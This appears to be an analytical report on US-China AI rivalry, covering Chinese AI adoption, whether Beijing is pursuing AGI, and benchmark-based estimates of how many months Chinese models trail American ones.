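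China's larger size inflates its robot total, as it does its number of chatbot users. China has roughly 100 million factory workers and the United States fewer than 13 million, which would give China about 200 robots for every 10,000 workers and the United States about 300. Narrower counts of Chinese factory workers, which leave out many small workshops, put China ahead. China installs more robots per worker on either count, though only slightly more on the broader one, with 295,000 for 100 million workers compared with 34,000 for 13 million in the United States.

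Robots are also an uncertain sign of AI use. Many industrial robots repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint, and need no AI. Froman predicts that small AI models will power or assist them all. If that happens, China's robots will give it an advantage, because a factory that already has robots, sensors and technicians can add AI more cheaply than one that has to buy everything at once. The robots are also evidence that Chinese companies can adopt a complicated technology quickly when it fits what they make.

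### The case that America is ahead

In November 2026 an article in *Foreign Affairs* disputed the common view that China is winning in AI adoption. According to Minval's Russian summary, it was aimed mainly at Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, who had said in October that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. The article's reasoning is very close to Ding's but puts more weight on software.

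Companies can use AI most easily where they already have digital records and cloud services (computing and software rented over the internet). American companies use cloud services more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Higher American prices must explain part of the gap in market size, so cloud use is the better guide. In a 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries, the United States ranked 17th and China was in the lower half. CSIS is undecided about which country leads in adoption, but it also counts low cloud use among China's weaknesses because upgrades are slower and harder to spread without the cloud.

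After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, many Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments announced that they had installed its models. Months later, analysts found that use was shallow and spreading slowly. Most had bought "all-in-one" machines, which are computers with the model already loaded, and had not connected them to their everyday software. A doctor can ask such a machine questions, but presumably has to type in the patient's history first.

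Small hospitals often had no systems for collecting the data the model needed. Many Chinese hospitals, especially in the countryside, still keep patient records on paper, and where electronic records exist they are often incomplete or follow different standards. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records, and hospitals have built AI into the record systems to suggest treatments, predict health risks and simplify billing.

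A hospital with an unused DeepSeek machine in an office could count towards the 70% adoption target for 2027, so reaching the target would not necessarily mean that AI was widely used. Foreign observers took OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in January 2026, as another sign of Chinese superiority. Enthusiasts and independent developers tried it, but security holes and disappointing results limited its spread. Small businesses usually want standard products that are easy to install and update, and China has fewer companies that sell them.

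Bai Runxuan, an analyst at the Chinese consultancy CCID, described the same gap in the trade newspaper China Electronics News in January 2026, calling the market for industry agents hot at both ends and hollow in the middle. Investors pay for models and chips, and customers want results, but few firms know both an industry and AI well enough to build reliable agents for it. The State Council seems to agree, since AI Plus calls for more companies that provide AI applications as a service.

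The article's evidence about universities is more mixed. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many joint university-company AI papers as Chinese researchers did, but that was before Chinese companies built their leading models. In 2023 and 2024, the United States had 150 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 38. This gap fits Ding's emphasis on wide training over a few excellent institutions. Chinese universities produce a large number of top researchers, but much of that talent seems to come from a small group of schools. However, one conference paper is a poor measure of whether a university can teach people to install software in a workplace such as a warehouse.

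The weakest part of the article is its objection to central planning. It warns that local officials who follow AI Plus strictly might move money from health care, where AI has proved useful, to the vague field of "global cooperation". This is possible, but the summary gives no example, and local officials have little to gain from spending their budgets on diplomacy. The article's other objection is that Beijing's preference for state companies keeps poor products on the market, which is more plausible given the unwanted data centres.

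Chinese consumers went from cash to paying by phone without much use of credit cards, and optimists expect companies to skip a stage in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen app already lets people order food, shop and book flights without switching between apps. This works because Alibaba owns the shopping and travel services, its affiliate Ant Group owns the payment service, and all of them already keep digital records. A rural hospital has nothing comparable to build on. China will probably do well where a large platform or a modern factory already collects the data, and much worse in the many small organisations that do not yet collect it.

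### Chinese arguments for scaling up

Several Chinese authors believe that their country should concentrate on AI applications because it is good at them. Huang Ping, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, made this case in a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. He thinks that China is weak at original breakthroughs, which take a technology "from 0 to 1", and strong at scaling and selling the technology, which takes it "from 1 to 10".

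Huang's explanation is partly cultural. The historian Joseph Needham asked why modern science arose in the West and not in China, which had long been better at applying knowledge to practical needs. Huang agrees with the philosopher Wu Guosheng that Chinese tradition valued learning for its usefulness more than knowledge for its own sake. This is hard to test, and the number of Chinese authors at the leading AI conferences seems to count against it. Huang's economic argument, which doesn't depend on the cultural one, is that if China gets more from a yuan spent on applications than from one spent on basic research, the government should use its own agencies and companies as customers and let local governments support what sells.

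Huang does not claim that China is ahead overall. His team interviewed researchers and companies in southern and eastern China for two years and found them much less confident than the general public. Most placed Chinese industry at a medium level of technology. He wants China to keep roughly level with the United States instead of trying to crush it, and he warns against pursuing complete self-sufficiency, because a country that depends on selling applications needs open markets.

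Huang's examples of Chinese strength are high-speed rail, 5G networks, mobile payments and electric cars, which a few large companies or the state built and millions of people then used without reorganising their own work. The *Foreign Affairs* examples are hospitals and small firms, which must each change their own records and routines before AI is of much use. Both accounts of China can therefore be true. Driverless taxis resemble Huang's examples, but an accounts department, like a hospital, has to change how it works to benefit much from AI.

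The State Council has followed only part of Huang's advice. AI Plus creates the government demand he asks for, but its first item is to speed up major scientific discoveries "from zero to one".

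## Whether China is trying to build artificial general intelligence

A contributor to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that the American case for racing to AGI assumes China is racing too. If Beijing only wants AI in its factories and hospitals, the two governments may have different goals. Beijing's aim is hard to determine because the Chinese term for AGI has two meanings and officials rarely make clear which one they mean.

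### One Chinese term, two English ones

The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), combines *tongyong*, "general" or "general-purpose", with *rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence". Chinese writers also use *tongyong* for "general-purpose large models" such as Qwen. An official who calls for *tongyong rengong zhineng* may therefore want a machine with a person's range of mental abilities, or just a model that can do more than one job.

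Specialists at CSET disagree about whether the Chinese term that can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" means the same thing as the English one. In CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, the summary of an interview, the translator chose "general purpose AI" on the grounds that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human thought. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team at CSET had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

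The term's origin supports Hannas and Chang's reading. Pei Wang proposed it for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI in the early 2000s. But for years officials seem to have used the term more loosely than Wang did. The last column of this table is a judgement from context.

| Date | Text | Use of the term | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | One mention, of mathematical models and theory | Unclear |
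| April 2023 | Politburo readout | Calls for attention to its development and to risks | General-purpose AI |
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | In the title and throughout | Mostly general-purpose AI |
| August 2025 | AI Plus | None | |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore" paths to it | AGI |

The April 2023 readout, which came five months after ChatGPT's release, was apparently the first statement attributed to Xi Jinping to include the term, according to Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, then explained that specialised AI performs set tasks, while general AI, "also known as strong AI", can combine text, images and speech and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) concludes that officials used the term to mean general-purpose AI.

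The definition itself is more ambitious than that, because "strong AI" is an old name for a machine with a humanlike mind, and most chatbots of 2023 could not find creative solutions to new problems. The newspaper defined something close to AGI, but the uses it had in mind were ordinary uses of the AI people already had. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) reports a commentary that listed office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting.

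The Beijing city government also mixed the two meanings. Much of its 2023 policy addressed ordinary needs, for example through a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, described in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The policy also promised to explore new paths to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems.

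The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is clearer. The government promises to "explore" paths towards 通用人工智能 and, in the next sentence, to develop general-purpose large models alongside models for particular industries. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the term must now mean something other than a general-purpose model, since the drafters treat the two as separate tracks. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This reading is convincing, but "explore" is a weaker commitment than the "decisive breakthroughs" the plan calls for in chips.

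The plan uses a stronger verb in a part that has attracted less attention. In its list of frontier projects, the government promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (Euclera's translation). The promise is in the entry on brain science, beside treatments for brain disease. The entry on AI covers chips, basic software, model design and research on how models reach decisions.

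### Evidence that Beijing wants something else

Gong Ke's remark that the AI Plus text mentions neither AGI nor chips is probably the plainest statement of this view. In the transcript Geopolitechs published, he added that the government understands the importance of AGI, even though it stresses adoption. On the same panel, Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said people tend to picture "one big supersystem" and call it AGI, whereas companies need many models for different purposes.

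Xi also told China's top leaders at a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to CSET's translation of the official report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). AEI, an American think tank, says the Politburo holds such sessions nearly every month on a topic Xi chooses. This was the first on AI since 2018.

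Helen Toner of CSET noted in a DigiChina forum that the report of the session doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It doesn't mention large language models or generative AI either, although DeepSeek had become famous three months earlier and Xi had met its founder. Because the report left out such widely discussed technology, its omission of AGI is only weak evidence of indifference.

*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in American Affairs, objects to the American habit of treating China's focus on applications as second best. It suggests that Beijing has made "a sincere and potentially well-founded judgment" that the gains from a general-purpose technology go to the people who find uses for it, a view it finds best expressed in Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*. Lee thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. Some public funding also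 favors applications. Hangzhou rewards a company with 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

But the same contributors warn against assuming that the government shares Lee's doubts about AGI, and they think it has not decided on a single approach. Their evidence therefore supports the more modest claim that Beijing has had no need to choose, because it expects to benefit from adopting AI whether or not AGI arrives. It does not show that Beijing is deliberately betting against AGI.

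Chan offers some reasons why China might not feel hurried. Chinese policymakers are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI, and they tend to treat AI like electricity or the internet, which no country "won". Many Chinese technologists also expect to catch up even if an American company gets there first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a summit at Tsinghua University in January 2026 that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear a rival's six-month lead, unless AGI improves itself too fast for others to copy.

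Chan also asks how outsiders could detect a secret sprint. He thinks Beijing would import as many Nvidia H200 chips as possible, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba to pool their computing power, and stop laboratories from publishing their best models. In February 2026 it was doing none of these, but the third has since become the least certain. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, while press reports indicated that Beijing was considering restricting exports of advanced ones.

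The Wire China also found no trace of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project for AGI. Chan's signs would reveal a crash programme of that kind but not a slower one, because a government that expected AGI in the 2040s might well protect its own chipmakers first.

### Evidence that Beijing is aiming at AGI

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest argument that Beijing wants AGI. It treats frontier breakthroughs and economy-wide use as inseparable parts of one strategy, in which applications bring growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research gives China control of the most capable systems. On this view, Gong's remark about adoption is compatible with a serious pursuit of AGI.

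That is a reasonable account of how the two aims could fit together, but its main evidence from 2025 is poor. In June the industry ministry held a meeting on AI in manufacturing, which Jamestown Foundation interprets as making AGI part of national industrial strategy. But the phrase it quotes from the ministry's report is 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), which the Five-Year Plan distinguishes from AGI. It also interprets the AI Plus targets as a benchmark for "applied AGI", although the term does not appear in that document. If using a general-purpose model in a steelworks counts as pursuing AGI, then so does any country's use of such models.

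The same article contains better evidence about institutions. Zhu Song-Chun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is supported by the city government and two ministries, is tasked with building agents that have core human cognitive abilities. In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on general AI in fields including robots and brain-inspired systems. Inner Mongolia and Anhui have also held "general AI" competitions, but these were for applications, and Anhui attracted teams partly by subsidizing projects that settled in the province. Officials there were probably pursuing ordinary industrial policy and using the term because it was fashionable.

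CSET checked the claims against scientific papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022. Most were about routine applications, but enough dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI that CSET's analysts concluded China's stated interest was genuine. The study shows that Chinese scientists were working on general AI before ChatGPT, but not how much the leadership cared, since universities everywhere support research that governments barely notice.

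The Five-Year Plan is therefore the best remaining evidence about the national government, and specialists disagree about how much its single phrase on AGI shows. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan called the government's signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thought it equally telling that they exist. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that such a plan commits state resources because it usually affects the promotion of provincial leaders. That is true of measurable targets, such as the adoption rates that Chongqing promised to reach early, but an instruction to "explore" sets no such target. The Tony Blair Institute notes that in 2006 Beijing changed the Chinese word for these plans from one that suggests prescription to one that suggests guidance.

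### What laboratory leaders say

The translation problem largely disappears in statements by the heads of Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview, "Our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. In a speech in autumn 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. He called its arrival a certainty and a starting point for artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people and improve itself.

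Others have made similar statements. Chan quotes Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, as saying that the company was founded to find out what AGI is. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot after the kind of ambitious mission he thought AGI required, and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has explained his approach to reaching it. This many examples cast some doubt on the claim in Chan's Brookings commentary that talk of AGI is the exception among Chinese developers, but they don't weaken his claim that the government is less interested in AGI than the companies are.

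These men had commercial reasons to make such claims. Zhang gave one such interview shortly before Z.ai went public, and Alibaba rents out computing power, so it gains if customers expect AI to need ever more of it. American executives have similar incentives, and people can believe claims that benefit them financially. Liang has the least obvious motive, since he made the remark while he was still refusing outside investors.

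Chinese laboratory leaders differ from their American counterparts mainly in how soon they expect AGI and whether they expect to build it first. Chan finds no Chinese equivalent of American executives' forecasts that AGI will arrive within a year or two, and a senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years. At the Tsinghua summit, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%, and one speaker suggested that even this was too optimistic (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*).

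### A route through the physical world

The leading theory in American laboratories of how to reach AGI is recursive self-improvement. An AI system becomes good enough at programming and research to help build its successor, which is better at both, and each round goes faster than the last. The whole process can take place inside a data centre. Qian reports that OpenAI aims to have AI build the next generation of itself in 2028.

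Many Chinese scientists describe a four-step loop that does. Qian pieces it together from their speeches and interviews, most clearly from one by Zhang Peng.

1. Developers build a multimodal model, one that handles images and sound as well as text.
2. They add a world model, which predicts how physical surroundings will change after an action. A language model can describe how to carry a full cup across a room, while a world model should predict that the cup will spill if the carrier turns too fast.
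3. They put the system into a robot, which acts and finds out what really happens. This is embodied AI.
4. The result goes back into training as a reward or penalty, and the improved system tries again.

Wu argues that AI should leave the data centre because a model trained on a fixed stock of text can't get beyond what people have already written. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began work on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from conversation with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from the physical world. He doubts that intelligence can develop without a body that perceives and acts.

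Trial and error is much slower for robots than for software. A robot that tries to pick up a cup every 30 seconds gets 2,880 attempts a day, and only more robots or more days can increase the total. With enough chips, a programming agent can run many copies of itself at once, each testing its work in seconds. Pursuing general intelligence through robots is therefore unlikely to produce the sudden jump that worries American officials. It would also favour a country with few advanced chips and many factories.

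The theory that AI progress depends less on chips is convenient for China, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Qian thinks the chip shortage encouraged Chinese researchers to develop such theories. Zhu Song-Chun says openly that Americans promote a story in which data, computing power and chips are barriers no other country can cross, and he wants China to explore alternatives such as learning from small amounts of data. But the idea is older than the shortage. Zhang Bo's work goes back four decades, and CSET finds that Beijing scientists were proposing embodied AI as an alternative route to AGI by 2021, a year before the main American chip controls. The controls probably made an existing idea more popular.

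Chinese researchers also do not agree on one route to AGI. DeepSeek has bet on mathematics and code, multimodal models and natural language, and shows no clear interest in robots. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the core. American companies such as Google DeepMind also build world models.

Chinese laboratories are also doing much of what American ones call recursive self-improvement. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in September 2025 that it was feeding records of its agents' work straight back into training, and that its system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Both claims are self-reported, and the number of new designs doesn't show how many were good. Neither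 laboratory used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who searched only for the American vocabulary would miss this work. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since better programming tools are useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI.

### Four groups with different aims

Much of the disagreement about "China" and AGI comes from quoting one group of people as evidence for another.

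The public evidence suggests that Party leaders want an advantage in AI generally. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and he wanted Chinese control of chips and software. AGI is a small part of this. According to CSET, the Party sets priorities in a proposal, which the state then turns into a longer outline. The proposal for the current plan was approved in October 2025. If Trivium is right that the outline was the first major national document to mention AGI, the term was presumably missing from the Party's proposal and added during the state's drafting.

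Ministries and local governments mostly want AI deployed, because that is what the central government measures. According to Qian, when they support robots they are probably thinking about a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce, not machines that improve themselves.

Several laboratories want AGI, and they also need customers. Scientists at universities and state institutes have the most elaborate ideas about how to reach it, and they present those ideas in the government's language. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research as part of AI Plus, and she thinks their influence is growing. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session, thinks AGI would sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. Qian adds that the plan's pairing of general-purpose and industry-specific models resembles a 2024 idea of Zhou Bowen,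 director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the drafters may have taken it from the industry ministry, which had used nearly the same pairing in June 2025.

Some Chinese companies and state-funded scientists are trying to build AGI. The government lets them, funds some of them and has now put the goal in writing, but it has not organised its AI policy around that goal. The Wire China is right that the release of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 shows Chinese laboratories had not given up on the frontier, despite Beijing's interest in applications. However, strong models from these laboratories are not evidence of the Politburo's aims.

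Public documents are good evidence of what Chinese leaders want officials to do, since officials can't follow instructions they never see, but poor evidence of anything the leaders want to keep secret. Chan argues that a government with a secret AGI programme would hardly let executives discuss AGI on podcasts or put the term in the names of state institutes. This openness makes a cover-up of the whole subject unlikely, but a secret military project could still exist. A large one would need advanced chips, which Chinese companies are already short of. They rent many of their chips abroad, where foreign governments can find out about them.

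Beijing's patience rests on the belief that China can copy whatever an American company achieves. If its leaders came to think that AGI was close and that latecomers could not catch up, existing documents, including the 2026 plan, would be a poor guide to what they did next.

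## How far Chinese models are behind the best American ones

Leaders of Chinese AI labs expect to match any American company's achievements fairly quickly, and since 2023 they usually have. By most measurements, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones, though published figures range from two to fourteen months. Much of that range comes from differences in what people measure.

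### From test scores to months

Evaluators measure the lag in months by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, then counting how long Chinese developers took to match an American model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It scores 136.6. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.3, so the lag at that level was a little over four months. The lag was about seven months for OpenAI's larger o1, released in December 2024, which no Chinese model seems to have passed until Alibaba released a Qwen3 model in July 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, still had no Chinese equal that December. Epoch's average lag since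 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Dividing the gap in points by the rate at which the best score rises gives another estimate of the lag. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. In December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, a gap of 9.4 points, or about eight months of progress at that rate.

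The lag measured in months can differ from the lag calculated from the gap in scores. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months and eight points behind the best closed ones on average, but at a rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. One reason for the difference may be that American scores rise in jumps. Suppose the best American model scores 150 from January to May and 158 from June. A Chinese model that reaches 150 in May is four months behind, but its score is equal to the American one. In June it is eight points behind, although its own score hasn't changed.

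The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI (2026)) borrows its method from school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI plots models' abilities against their release dates, fits a line through each country's best models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines.

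The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

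### The main estimates

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measures the gap only on hacking tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American evaluator CAISI, repeats CAISI's earlier evaluation on a newer Chinese model. Graylin gives one of the estimates most favorable to China, writing that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Global Times, gives the gap as a percentage rather than in months.

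| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
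| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | Ratings on Arena, a site where users vote | American lead of 2.7% |
| Graylin, 2026 | Not stated | 2 to 3 months |

The July figures for GLM-5.2 come from comparing release dates. Z.ai released the model in June. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

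Graylin's figure is the hardest to defend, because he gives no method and every test-based estimate in the table is longer. His figure may reflect the companies' own claims. DeepSeek, for example, said V4 Pro was about as capable as American models only two months older.

### Why the estimates differ

Chinese models are closer to the best American ones on public tests than on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (2026) reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, done before GLM-5.2 appeared. He found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

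CAISI saw the same pattern in V4 Pro. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with matching Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, but on PortBench CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8.

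Laboratories outside China also train towards known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many laboratories buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and calls this the industry standard. The difference between public and private results could mean that Chinese laboratories do this more, or that their models are weaker at the long, unfamiliar work that PortBench tests. Either way, a customer with unfamiliar work would get worse results than the public scores suggest.

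The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as part of the US government, has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's May chart showed a widening gap, while an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two months later it reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2.

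Old tests distinguish very little between models once they all score near 100%. On a set of school competition problems, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 92%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

User votes also make models look closer than hard tasks do, because most people ask questions that several models answer well. On Arena, people see two answers to their question, without knowing which models wrote them, and pick the better one. A percentage lead in these ratings is hard to interpret because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If the top rating is around 1,500 and the scale works as in chess, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. The difference between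 user votes and hard tasks explains why Stanford reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead since early 2025, while Epoch AI says that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, came closer to the best American models on published benchmarks than in tests of hacking ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), evaluators gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never built an attack that took full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the 41. In a simulated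 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it is still able to break into a small, badly defended network.

Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are now nearly the same because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A strong closed Chinese model could make China's lag shorter than the open-weight lag, but in 2025 this made little difference. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, and its best open model scored almost exactly the same.

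CAISI's May comparison covered only publicly released models, and a developer that keeps its best model back for testing looks less advanced than it is in such a comparison. In July CAISI included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the test with the Chrome flaws, compared with 41% for the best publicly released American model and 21% for GLM-5.2. If American companies delay more releases, the measured lag between public models will shrink even if no Chinese laboratory improves. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but there is little public evidence of that.

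### Is the lag shrinking?

The clearest evidence that the gap is shrinking comes from tests of hacking ability. UK AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by mid-2026. It tested them on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on the networks, but UK AISI treats those results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. It also warned that its findings could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were two of the largest jumps it had seen.

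On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party claimed that this had partly happened. They cite an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committees conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity.

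The committees' own example implies a lag of five months, which is too small a drop from six to call a collapse. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that Epoch's cyber index, a broader measure, places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The committees make a stronger argument when they say that a capability Anthropic judged too dangerous to release is now available to anyone, since that would be alarming however long the lag.

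In general ability, Chinese models in 2026 are behind the best American ones by a sensible estimate of six to seven months, with a longer lag on unfamiliar tasks and a shorter one on popular tasks. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Dan Wang, in The Freedom Frequency, and David Sacks both put it at six to nine months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag would grow to as much as nine months.

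### DeepSeek in January 2025

In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a language model, and a month later R1, a reasoning model built on it. DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions or more, drew worldwide attention. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in a day, about 17% of its market value, and the Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Investors reasoned that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few.

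The $6 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, not from R1. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The same report said that this figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also excluded what DeepSeek had paid for chips, staff and failed attempts. DeepSeek was open about what the figure covered, but people compared it with the total budgets of American companies, which cover far more than one training run.

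The difference between individual training runs is smaller but still impressive. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.7 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times as many, although it calls the Claude figure speculative. R1 still scores nine points higher. But it came out seven months later, and methods improve quickly, so part of DeepSeek's advantage came from training later.

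DeepSeek's R1 was closer to the frontier than the company's models were for most of the following two years. It was about three points behind o1, or less than three months of progress at the frontier's usual speed. By December 2025, DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind the frontier. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, security and cost. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did better on cost the next year, when it was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

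Cloutier and colleagues claim that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, since Microsoft offered R1 to its cloud customers, but the comparison explains how Chinese models could become far more useful after 2025 without getting closer to the best American ones. Even so, Qian thinks many people in Washington are "still living in the DeepSeek shock."

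### How far behind should China be?

The United States has somewhere between five and 16 times as much compute as China, depending on what one counts. If the compute used to train the best models grows fivefold every year, a country with one fifth of the compute can do today what the leader could do a year ago. For any ratio *R*, the lag in years is

*L* = ln *R* / ln 5

At fivefold annual growth, a ratio of seven implies a lag of about 14.5 months, and a ratio of 16 implies about 21 months. The observed lag of 6.5 months would correspond to a ratio of only 2.4. Fivefold growth is itself an estimate, and at fourfold growth a ratio of seven would imply a lag of nearly 17 months.

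The formula also assumes that Chinese laboratories are as far behind in methods as in compute. New methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level, so a shortage of chips delays Chinese researchers less if their methods are always as good as the leader's. In that case, if more compute and better methods together multiply the leader's "effective" compute by 13 each year, 13 replaces 5 in the formula.

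| American compute as a multiple of China's | Lag if methods are late too | Lag if methods are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 7 | 14.5 months | 9 months |
| 16 | 21 months | 13 months |

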